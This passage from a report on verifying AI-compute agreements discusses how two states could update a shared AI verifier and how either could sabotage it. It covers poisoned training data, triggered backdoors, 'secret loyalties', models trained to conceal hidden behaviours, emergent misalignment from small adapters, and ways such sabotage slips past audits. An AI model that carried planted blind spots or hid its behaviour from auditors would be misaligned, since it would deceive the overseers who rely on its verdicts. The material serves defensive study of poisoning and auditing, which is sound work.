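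None of these projects has made the complete training of a model as large as the verifier exactly repeatable. This may not matter much for U2, because the original weights stay fixed and A and B could both train the adapter and compare hashes. For U3, it depends on where the base model comes from. If A and B start from a company's model and the company keeps its training data secret, they can prove every step after the base model but not how the base model itself was trained. To close this gap, they would have to train their own base model, which would probably take closer to the ten weeks on 960 GPUs.

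### Matching hashes and harmful data

Even a perfect replay proves only where the weights came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims" about the data. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, although the auditor learns exactly which data could have caused them.

This is useful, but the data may be far too large to read. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, and at one minute each, one person would need nearly 2,800 working years to read them. Suppose B contributes logs that train the verifier to overlook one kind of violation, and A accepts them into the declared data without noticing. When A replays the run, every hash will match, and A's copy of the verifier will overlook those violations just as B's does.

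## Deliberate blind spots introduced through contributed data and patches

A party has used B's logs to plant a blind spot in the verifier. A party can also create one with a patch, or by withholding examples that the verifier needed to learn from.

Other faults can look similar. Suppose the current verifier misses 5% of violations and raises false alarms on 1% of honest logs, whichever party the logs come from. An update might then change the results in one of these ways:

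| Fault | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of accuracy | 12% for both parties | 2% for both |
| False-alarm bias against B | 5% for both | 1% for A, 4% for B |
| Honest gap | Nearly all of one rare kind | 1% for both |
| Deliberate blind spot | Nearly all of one rare kind | 1% for both |

An accidental gap and a deliberate blind spot can produce exactly the same verdicts and differ only in how they arose. Both are easy to overlook in an average miss rate. If one rare kind of violation makes up 0.5% of the test violations, missing all of it raises the overall miss rate from 5% to only about 5.5%.

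A blind spot can also be a backdoor that works only when the party adds a trigger to a log. This is harder to find because the verifier still reports the same violation without the trigger. According to *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS, systematic political bias is the least worrying kind of tampering because ordinary tests reveal it fairly easily. The report describes triggered backdoors as already feasible and says later models could have a "secret loyalty", working for an attacker in many situations without any trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) says people can already train simple secret loyalties into open models, and that these evade audits that consist only of questioning the model.

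### Why retraining gives each party an opening

A and B each hold the examples that matter most. For example, only A can supply and explain logs from its own data centres. Suppose A pauses its training runs whenever electricity is expensive, so the log of one large run looks like dozens of small ones. If A labels the pieces as separate small runs, U3 will learn to clear an oversized run that pauses often enough. A's engineers may have mislabelled the pieces on purpose, or they may have copied the labels from a scheduling program that gives each piece a new number.

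A doesn't have to falsify anything, either. It can leave paused runs out of its contribution and hope that the verifier handles them badly.

### The contest to fool a warhead inspector

Both sides can read a patch, but they may still miss harmful code hidden in it. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write clear, innocent-looking code that secretly does something harmful. Its founder, Scott Craver, ran the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction. *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016) describes the task and the outcome.

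In the task, two imaginary states have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads. Their detector works like Kütt and colleagues' prototype: it compares gamma rays and gives the inspectors only a yes or no. Entrants wrote the comparison code, which had to work properly on ordinary measurements but accept a fake under conditions the inspected state could arrange. Entries earned more points if they were short and readable, and if their flaws looked like innocent mistakes when found.

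The contest drew more than 40 entries. Some worked only if the inspected state tampered with the computer, for example by changing its clock. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not completely rule out such tampering, because of who has physical custody of the machines.

The winning entry, by Linus Åkesson, was 66 lines long. Without any tampering, the inspected state could present an object containing only a little fissile material and still pass. Craver found nothing suspicious in the code except one flaw that a reader could easily miss. *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016) describes the contest's aim as covert behaviour that "can plausibly be explained away as a bug."

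The Register's *Winning Underhand C Contest code silently tricks nuke inspectors* illustrates how a deliberate blind spot could let a state that had promised to destroy 950 nuclear warheads present 50 real ones and 900 conventional ones, and receive credit for all 950. NTI warned in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing code for arms-control verification.

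The judges knew that every entry contained such a flaw, so the contest doesn't measure how often reviewers would miss one. But the entrants had only three months and competed for $1,000, and a state could spend far more on a patch.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This would suit U1, because a parser for log files need not contain secrets. A and B could also each write their own version of U1 from the specification and keep both running. If A had hidden a flaw in its version, the two outputs would differ when A used it, and people could look at the log. Writing a few dozen lines twice takes little work. This would not help if the specification were wrong, and it would not work for the 8 billion weights, which the parties can't write by hand.

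If B finds a flaw like Åkesson's in a patch from A, B can reject the patch but will have trouble showing that A put the flaw there on purpose.

### How few examples a party needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents through the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

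They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model with 8 billion weights, the same size as A and B's verifier, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many harmful examples they needed.

These behaviours were simple, so a blind spot for a complicated violation might take more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first round of training survives the later rounds that make a base model safe and useful. But if A contributes 200,000 logs to U3, ten times as many harmful examples (2,500) would still be only 1.25% of its share.

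Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that training data can carry a trait that appears nowhere in it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 examples, and asked it about its favourite animal. In one version, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after.

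The effect was fragile. When the researchers removed the student's standing instructions before asking, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also depended on the adapter's size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights, so U3 may be safer from it than U2. However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) planted preferences that survived independent filtering and paraphrasing of the training data.

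A model's preference for wolves is very different from a blind spot for paused runs, and none of these experiments used data-centre logs. Still, A and B could sensibly refuse any logs, labels or explanations written by the other side's AI, and accept only records that came directly from the machines.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. Let h be a normally trained model, h′ a backdoored one, and T any test that finishes in a reasonable time. Then

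Pr[T raises an alarm on h′] − Pr[T raises an alarm on h] ≈ 0.

The test is no more likely to raise an alarm on the backdoored model than on the clean one, so its result is useless.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two kinds of proof. One uses digital signatures and applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It shows that someone who lacks the attacker's key and can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and it does not cover an examiner who can also read the weights, as A and B can.

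The other kind of blind spot stays hidden even from an examiner who has the weights and all the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. But the proof covers only two simple types of model, not large language models, and it assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems.

To use either method, a party needs control over the weights or the random numbers. An exact replay of the training run would prevent A from altering the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest generating the random numbers jointly, which A and B would do by each supplying half of the seed. The training data would then be the main remaining way to introduce a blind spot.

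*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for the case where an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

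Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With a rule as irregular as a cipher, neither side did better than guessing.

This helps B only if B has examples that it knows contain the trigger, and A will not point them out. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the examples to a secret key, as A might when it chooses which logs to contribute.

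### Searching a finished model

Without trigger examples, B can still search the finished model for suspicious behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well such searches work. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was then trained not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

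The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which gave the model many varied texts to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. The best tool's advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confessing.

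The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind today's best models, so an investigator running on a current model would probably do better. But the investigator knew that every model was hiding something. B would not know whether U3 was, and would also have to decide when to stop looking.

Microsoft has a scanner that looks for triggers in training examples that a model has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant advance, although in a harder test it reconstructed a working trigger in only most of the six models. It mainly finds fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context. It also needs the memorised examples to appear when the model writes freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 texts sampled from a backdoored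 model was related to the backdoor.

Detection becomes much easier once somebody knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified triggered prompts almost perfectly from the internal activity of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but the researchers had chosen the triggers themselves.

A and B should use all these methods, since each could catch a careless saboteur. But a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that U3 is clean.

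### Rules for contributed data and how a party could get around them

The most obvious rule is to share all the training data. Suppose A agrees despite its wish for secrecy, and B's experts read 1,000 of A's 200,000 logs. If 250 of the 200,000 are harmful, the experts have a 71% chance of seeing at least one, but they may not recognise it. The log of a paused run, for example, contains nothing strange because only its label is wrong.

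B therefore needs evidence for the labels. Two pieces of training belong to the same run if one starts from the weights that the other saved, and hashes of those weights could prove this without revealing them. The parties could also stage violations together in a shared data centre, so that both know the correct labels from the start, but A could still leave out its preferred method of cheating.

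Equal quotas offer little protection, even though they look fair. If A needs 250 harmful examples, it can fit them into almost any quota. Limiting each party's share of the data might help more against the preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted, because the strength of those preferences depended on the share of affected data rather than the number of examples. Quotas can also keep out data the verifier needs. If only A uses the new type of training run, most examples of that type have to come from A.

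If the jointly supplied seed determines the order of the training data, a trainer cannot arrange the examples. That would not have stopped the attack by Souly and colleagues, who placed their poisoned documents at random.

In **independent filtering**, each side screens the other's data with its own software. This can catch crude attacks, but one side could also delete the other's logs that would have taught the verifier to recognise the deleting side's violations. Each side should be able to challenge an example but not remove it alone, and the parties should record every deletion.

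Secret tests make it harder for A to prepare a model that passes. If B suspects that A will pause its runs, B can include some paused runs in the tests. The tests work well against methods of cheating that B has imagined, but a trigger defeats them unless B happens to include it.

### Retraining U3 without one party's data

A and B can also train U3 three times, once with all the data, once without A's contribution, and once without B's. If the version trained without A's data catches more violations than the version trained on all the data, something in A's data is probably causing the misses.

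Suppose U3 starts from a base model that the parties trained on public text. They then fine-tune it on 600,000 logs, with 200,000 from A, 200,000 from B and 200,000 from staged exercises. Because random numbers also affect the result, they train each version five times with different seeds. The average shares of violations caught are:

| Kind of violation | All data | Without A's | Without B's |
|---|---|---|---|
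| Ordinary oversized run | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Run split between sites | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| Run that pauses often | 38% | 88% | 35% |

When trained without A's data, the verifier gets worse at recognising split runs, which is normal if A supplied good examples, but much better at recognising paused runs. If results for the same data differ by only about three percentage points between seeds, chance can't explain a gap of 50 points. The parties can then retrain the verifier with smaller portions of A's data left out to find the logs responsible.

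The computing time needed depends on whether the parties contribute only to the fine-tuning data or also to the base model's training text. If each log has 4,000 tokens, the fine-tuning data comes to 2.4 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the 4 trillion that a base model might need. At the speed estimated for reproducible training, the base model would take ten weeks on 960 GPUs, and one round of fine-tuning on all the logs would take about an hour on the same GPUs. A round that leaves out one party's logs would take about 40 minutes, so the 15 rounds of both kinds would take nearly 12 hours in total. If the parties had also contributed to the base model's text, they would need to train two more base models, which would take another 20 weeks even with only one seed for each version. They should therefore keep their own contributions out of the base model where possible.

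This comparison found the problem only because the tests included paused runs. If the blind spot needs a trigger that the tests lack, all three versions will pass. B could address this by continuing to run the version trained without A's data beside the approved one, since the two would disagree when A used its trigger. But the extra version would be less familiar with A's honest work. If it raised false alarms on 6% of A's 10,000 honest logs a year instead of 1%, people would have about ten more alarms to check each week, and A would have to reveal parts of those logs.

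Leaving out A's data also cannot reveal a blind spot caused by data A never contributed. If A withheld all its paused runs and nobody else had any, every version might miss such runs. The comparison also doesn't cover the public text used to train the base model. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and A could do so without contributing anything under its own name.

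Finally, A could bribe one of B's engineers to insert the harmful logs. Removing B's data would then improve the verifier, which would make B look guilty.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first looking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that something similar can work for backdoors. Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping around at a fixed limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and calculates

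P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

The random number cancels out, so the correct answer is still x + y. But the program worked on random-looking inputs, so corrupting the particular sum x + y doesn't help an attacker. All three steps are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. If the user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of error quickly becomes tiny.

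Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods work regardless of how the attacker built the model, provided the correct answers nearly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. For the verifier, though, nobody knows how to replace one log with several random logs whose verdicts together determine the right answer. The methods might suit a simple part of the job, such as adding up computing time, but A and B can do that with ordinary code they can both read.

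More training on clean data is easier to apply. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened the backdoors they had planted, at a rate that depended on the planting method. But the signature-based backdoors in the 2022 proof can survive such training. A and B could finish U3 with a round of training on staged examples only. They should then repeat their tests, because this round could also make the verifier forget something useful.

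### An accusation without proof

Suppose B traces the blind spot for paused runs to 300 wrong labels in A's data. A replies that its scheduling program numbered the pieces separately and that nobody noticed.

The pattern of errors is some evidence that A mislabeled the runs deliberately. If A mislabels 0.1% of its other logs, B would expect about two errors among 2,000 paused runs, not 300. This rules out isolated careless mistakes, but a faulty program would also repeat the same error. B could ask for the program and the records of who changed it. It could also check whether A started larger paused runs soon after U3 took effect, and whether A's staff had reported the problem internally. A whistleblower or intercepted messages might show whether A acted deliberately, but B may be unwilling to reveal its intelligence sources.

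The existence of a blind spot is even weaker evidence that someone planted it. Researchers have found natural triggers in ordinary models, so B could search the shared weights for a weakness and accuse A of planting it. Signed hashes would at least show which party supplied each log, but not whether one of its employees was working for the other side.

Omissions are the hardest to prove deliberate because A can say that it had no examples or didn't think they mattered. The parties could require each side, when it contributes data, to declare every type of training run it operates. If inspectors later find that A was already pausing its runs and left this off the list, B can show that the declaration was false without having to prove what A's engineers were thinking.

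The repair should be the same whether or not the blind spot was deliberate. Once both sides can reproduce the fault, they should correct the labels, retrain the verifier, and recheck the sealed logs with the new version. If repairs required proof of sabotage, A could keep the blind spot for as long as it could dispute the evidence. Any oversized runs that the new version finds should count against A's limit even if the labels were wrong by accident, because A gained the same advantage either way.

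Intent matters more for punishment. If A and B treated every bad label as cheating, engineers would have reason to hide their mistakes. A party that promptly reports its own error should face no penalty beyond having to repair it. A false declaration, or a fault that a party knew about and used, violates the agreement, and the governments would have to decide how to respond.

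## Small adapter updates compared with full retraining

Once A and B have corrected the labels for paused runs, they have to retrain the verifier but can choose how much of it to change. An adapter like U2 leaves the original weights alone, whereas U3 replaces them all. The adapter is easier to repeat, compare and remove, but it can still be unsafe, because even a small number of parameters can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

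### How an adapter works

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W to get its output. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, now the standard way to make an adapter. It keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

(B and A are the usual names for these matrices and have nothing to do with the two states.)

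If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The adapter therefore adds

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers,

or 0.4% of the original matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins.

The rank limits the kinds of change the adapter can make. At rank 8, it can respond to only eight patterns in the layer's input, and it adds one fixed pattern to the output for each. But the product BA is the same size as W, and adding it usually changes all 16.8 million entries. The 0.4% is therefore the number of trainable values relative to the size of W, not the share of W that changes.

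*How Low Can You Go* (2026) counts about 81 million numbers in a rank-32 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights. U2 has 40 million, so by that measure its rank is probably near 16.

Some updates are even smaller. Researchers can edit a single fact in a model, such as the location of a data centre, by calculating a change to one or a few matrices instead of training on examples. A and B would do better to keep such facts in the reference database, where both can read them. Changing only the prompt or a threshold leaves the weights unchanged but can still flip many verdicts.

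### What A and B gain from a small update

Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can remove a merged adapter by subtracting the matrix product BA from the weights. Because of rounding, the subtraction may not restore the original bits exactly, so parties A and B should keep the adapter in a separate file and never merge it into the original weights. The original weights then keep their approved hash, and switching the adapter off restores the old verifier. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that one server can hold many adapters in memory over the same original weights. The same machine could therefore run the verifier on each log with and without U2.

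A small update also takes little computation to repeat. Suppose U2 needs 50,000 logs of 4,000 tokens each. Retraining all 8 billion weights on these logs would take about 80 GPU-hours at the speed estimated earlier for reproducible training. *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, estimates that training an adapter takes about 67% as much computation as full retraining.

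| | Numbers trained | GPU-hours for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the old base (U2) | 40 million | 54 |
| All weights, starting from the old base | 8 billion | 80 |
| New base trained from scratch (U3) | 8 billion | 1.6 million |

The main advantage of an adapter is that it leaves the approved base file unchanged. Most of the saving comes from starting from the old base, so if cost were the only concern, A and B could just as well retrain all of its weights on the 50,000 logs.

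Some of the earlier testing also still applies. If U2 changes the verifier's verdict on 300 of 100,000 stored logs, people can read all 300. On the other 99,700, the verifier agrees with a version that both sides have already examined. This comparison gives little evidence about logs unlike the stored ones, including any that contain a trigger.

### When a few numbers change a lot

Two groups of experiments show that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. The argument for small updates depends on the unstated premise that the change in behaviour will also be small.

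Some studies use small adapters to improve a model deliberately. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter with only 13 numbers, which take up as much storage as 26 letters of plain text. On one test of school mathematics, it raised the score of a model with about 7 billion weights from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 88% for the untrained model, so part of that rise may come from how the researchers ran the test. More convincingly, the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with the 13-number adapter, compared with 55.2% when training changed all the weights.

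Morris and colleagues got these gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each. When they trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the school mathematics score reached only 83%. The adapter probably taught the model very little mathematics and mainly brought out an ability it already had. This should concern A and B because an old verifier may also contain unwanted behaviors that a tiny change could bring out.

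The other group concerns accidental damage. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and showed that training on bad advice in other subjects also causes it. Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than training on obviously wrong ones, and reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors.

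A very small adapter can produce the same effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice and added it to a model with 14 billion weights. When asked eight harmless questions, 50 times each, the model soon began to give coherent but harmful answers. A standard test using harmful requests showed no strong sign of the problem. A and B could similarly miss damage from U2 if they tested only the abilities they expected it to affect.

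A lower-rank adapter can even cause broader damage. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers trained a model with 32 billion weights to write insecure code. As the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 64, the model wrote insecure code more often, but its misbehaviour on other subjects fell close to zero. The proposed explanation is that a larger adapter has room to learn the narrow skill separately, while a small one has to shift the whole model in a direction it has already learned. The pattern did not appear in smaller models, so it may not apply to a verifier with 8 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which discusses this work, reports a broad misbehaviour rate of 4.75% in one low-rank run, and an average score could easily hide a fault of that size.

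The most useful evidence for U2 comes from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on bad answers from one combination of subject and task, such as medical advice or financial summaries, and tested them on all twelve combinations. The misbehaviour spread more strongly to the same task on other subjects than to other tasks on the same subject. U2 trains the verifier to judge logs of a new type of training run, and the verifier also judges logs to detect every other violation. A and B should therefore expect any side effects to appear in its verdicts on old violations.

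These results show that A and B cannot skip tests just because an adapter is small, but the researchers used deliberately bad data and measured chatbots' answers, so they have not shown that a well-made U2 would damage the verifier. U2 could also conceal a lot of data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per weight. If an adapter stored only half as much per weight, U2 could hold about 10 megabytes, enough for a long list of triggers or for passages from the secret logs used to train it. If A supplies those logs, giving B the finished adapter could reveal parts of them.

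### Comparing the verifier before and after

Because A and B have both versions, they can compare the models' internals as well as their verdicts. Researchers call this model diffing.

One method compares activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. They averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens and translated them into words. For a model trained on false claims about baking, words such as "culinary" appeared even though the web text was about other things. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that had no access to the results but could ask each model 50 questions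 did so for 39%.

Another method builds a shared dictionary of features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning. The tool for this, a crosscoder, learns how strongly each feature appears in each version. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a simple ratio for sorting them:

R = strength before ÷ (strength before + strength after).

A feature with R near 0.5 exists in both versions, and one with R near 0 is new, so R could give reviewers a manageable list of new features. In a related experiment, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning shifted only 7% to 27% of a dictionary's features and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change.

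The simplest method compares the scores that each version gives to possible next tokens. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the old model's scores from the new model's and counted which tokens rose most often. The paper tested this on a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had given 52 hidden biases and then trained to conceal them. One pass turned up words related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to a belief that automatic graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. Some biases appeared only when the comparison text was in Spanish or contained mathematics, so A and B should run this comparison for U2 on real logs as well as on web text.

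These methods work best on narrow training. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated document for every ten training documents, the traces in the activations became much weaker. At equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no traces. Kocher and colleagues' comparison of outputs did better at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated documents for each relevant one.

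This creates a conflict for U2, because mixing ordinary logs into the training data helps the verifier keep its old skills but makes the adapter harder to inspect. A and B could train two adapters from the same contributed examples, one with ordinary logs mixed in and one without. They would use the mixed version and search the other for signs of what the adapter learned from the contributed examples. The extra run is practical, at about 54 GPU-hours.

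Deliberate hiding is a more serious problem. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs, and found that none resisted both of the backdoor-hiding techniques they tested. A and B should use several methods together, since a saboteur would then have to defeat all of them. But most of these methods rely on finding telltale words, and a habit of overlooking paused runs may not produce any.

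### What adapters fail to learn

If the verifier could learn everything it needs through adapters, A and B would rarely have a reason to accept something as hard to examine as U3. The comparisons give conflicting results on how much an adapter can learn.

Thinking Machines Lab tested adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, separately for each rank. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate can make adapters look worse than they are.

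*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reported less favourable results for adapters on procedures with many steps. Full fine-tuning outperformed them at every rank in all three areas studied, which included travel and insurance. In a travel model with 3 billion weights, even a perfect rank-128 adapter could have reproduced at most 42.5% of the change that full fine-tuning made, measured by the sum of squares. Scores on the travel task also fell as the rank rose, which a simple lack of capacity cannot explain.

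The verifier does both kinds of task. With 50,000 examples, an adapter could probably learn to recognise the traffic pattern of a new training run. Tracing a run through several sites, adding up its computing time and comparing the total with a declaration is closer to a long procedure.

Safety filters, which sort prompts into harmful and harmless, resemble the verifier more closely. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated such a filter to stop ten new kinds of attack. Adapters and full fine-tuning both reached a median success rate of 100% against the attacks. On familiar prompts, the filter with adapters scored 85% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 80% for the fully fine-tuned filter. This suggests U2 would impair the verifier's existing skills less than retraining all the old weights on the same logs.

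Adapter updates and full retraining can produce equal scores while changing a model's weights differently. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) explains that adapters add new directions to the weights, almost unrelated to the original ones, and that these new directions cause forgetting. It also cites a finding that some earlier reports of equal performance were based on using the same data both to choose the best version and to score it, which inflates the results.

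### Choosing between U2 and U3

These comparisons train the same base model in two ways, whereas U3 would start from a newer base. U3's main benefit would come from abilities the old base lacked, which no comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning can measure.

Suppose the verifier catches 60% of violations hidden in complicated code. A and B can test whether the old base is the obstacle by training adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on the same examples, then retraining all the old base's weights. If every version of the old base levels off near 70% and a newer base reaches 90% with the same examples, they have a good reason to want U3. If the rank-64 adapter reaches 89%, they can avoid the disruption of U3.

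Full retraining can also fix gaps in the record of where the weights came from, provided A and B train the new base themselves. An adapter update leaves any such gaps in place because it keeps the old base.

However, they would need ten weeks on 960 GPUs and would have no earlier version of the same model to fall back on. A saboteur would also have much more opportunity to tamper with the training text, since a few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens can be enough. Most before-and-after comparisons also assume that one model descends from the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) built shared dictionaries for unrelated models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and used one to translate a behavioural direction from one model to the other. The same method might make it possible to compare U3 with its predecessor, but only if the dictionary matches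 the two models' features correctly.

U2 would not fit the new base, because its numbers are corrections to the old weights. A and B would have to repeat the training on the new type of training run, this time with U3, using the same examples if they had kept them.

An adapter is the sensible choice for the new type of run. U3 makes sense only when tests show that the old base is limiting the verifier's performance, and A and B should begin work on it well before the need becomes urgent.

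### A limit on the number of adapters

After U2 come other adapters, and each one changes the model that the next one builds on:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃.

Suppose A and B train the third adapter with the first two switched on. If they later find a blind spot in the first and remove it, nobody will have tested the remaining combination. Five adapters give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of on and off, and ten give 1,024. Easy removal is therefore an advantage only for the most recent adapter. The combined update also grows as adapters are added, so five adapters of rank 16 can together change a matrix as much as one of rank 80.

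A simple rule would allow, say, five adapters before a full retraining is due. Both sides could then plan for the date and the cost, and neither could keep an old base model in use indefinitely by proposing another adapter.

But the number would be arbitrary. No experiment seems to show that five is safer than ten, and repeated updates do not all have the same effect. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad advice, then good, then bad again. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to cure the model and protect it from the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model went wrong again. Most of the apparent cure had come from the difference in length. Askin and colleagues found that good data on almost any task undid most of the damage, so a corrective adapter can work. A and B should still check that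 it has fixed the fault and not just changed the style.

A party could also exploit a fixed number. If A wanted a full retraining because it had already placed poisoned text on public websites, it could propose five harmless adapters to use up the allowance. A could also block further updates, if it wanted none, by waiting for the fifth adapter and then voting against U3.

A and B can avoid much of the problem if, for each update, they return to the original weights and train one new adapter on all the examples approved so far, instead of stacking adapters. Training on even 600,000 logs would take less than 1,000 GPU-hours, and only one adapter would be active at a time. They would have to repeat the tests for the older violations, but they should do that after any update.

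Both sides would still need to know when adapter updates are no longer enough. They could start preparing a full retraining when the combined adapter scores two percentage points below the last fully examined version on any old violation, or when a higher rank no longer helps it learn a new one. A limit of five updates or three years could serve as a backstop in case they disagree about the measurements. Reaching the limit should oblige both sides to start work on a successor, but it should not block further adapters in the meantime. If it did, the party with more to hide would gain by delaying U3.

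## Testing an updated verifier before it replaces the old one

Whether A and B train an adapter or a whole new model, they have to decide if the result is good enough to install. An acceptance test is one that a changed verifier must pass before it replaces the baseline. The test needs more than a single accuracy figure, because it should give evidence that the update does what was promised, that nothing that worked before has broken, and that the errors have not shifted in one party's favour.

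### A better score that favours one party

Suppose A and B test U3 on 10,000 logs whose correct verdicts they know. The old version gets 95% right and U3 gets 96%. U3 corrects 300 of the old version's 500 mistakes, but it also gets 200 logs wrong that the old version judged correctly:

9,500 + 300 − 200 = 9,600.

Each of those 200 is a negative flip, a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If each party supplied 1,000 staged violations and 4,000 honest logs, the errors might divide like this:

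| Logs | Old errors | Corrected | Negative flips | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's violations | 50 | 10 | 120 | 160 |
| A's honest logs | 200 | 150 | 10 | 60 |
| B's violations | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| B's honest logs | 200 | 110 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 200 | 400 |

U3 misses 16% of A's violations, up from 5%, while its false alarms against A have fallen from 5% to 1.5%. Both changes help A. For B, the share of missed violations has fallen from 5% to 3%. Even separate accuracy scores for each party don't show the shift in A's favor, because accuracy has risen on both A's logs (to 95.6%) and B's (to 96.4%).

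A and B should therefore measure missed violations and false alarms separately for each party, and compare each rate with the old version's. A simple measure of the shift in missed violations is

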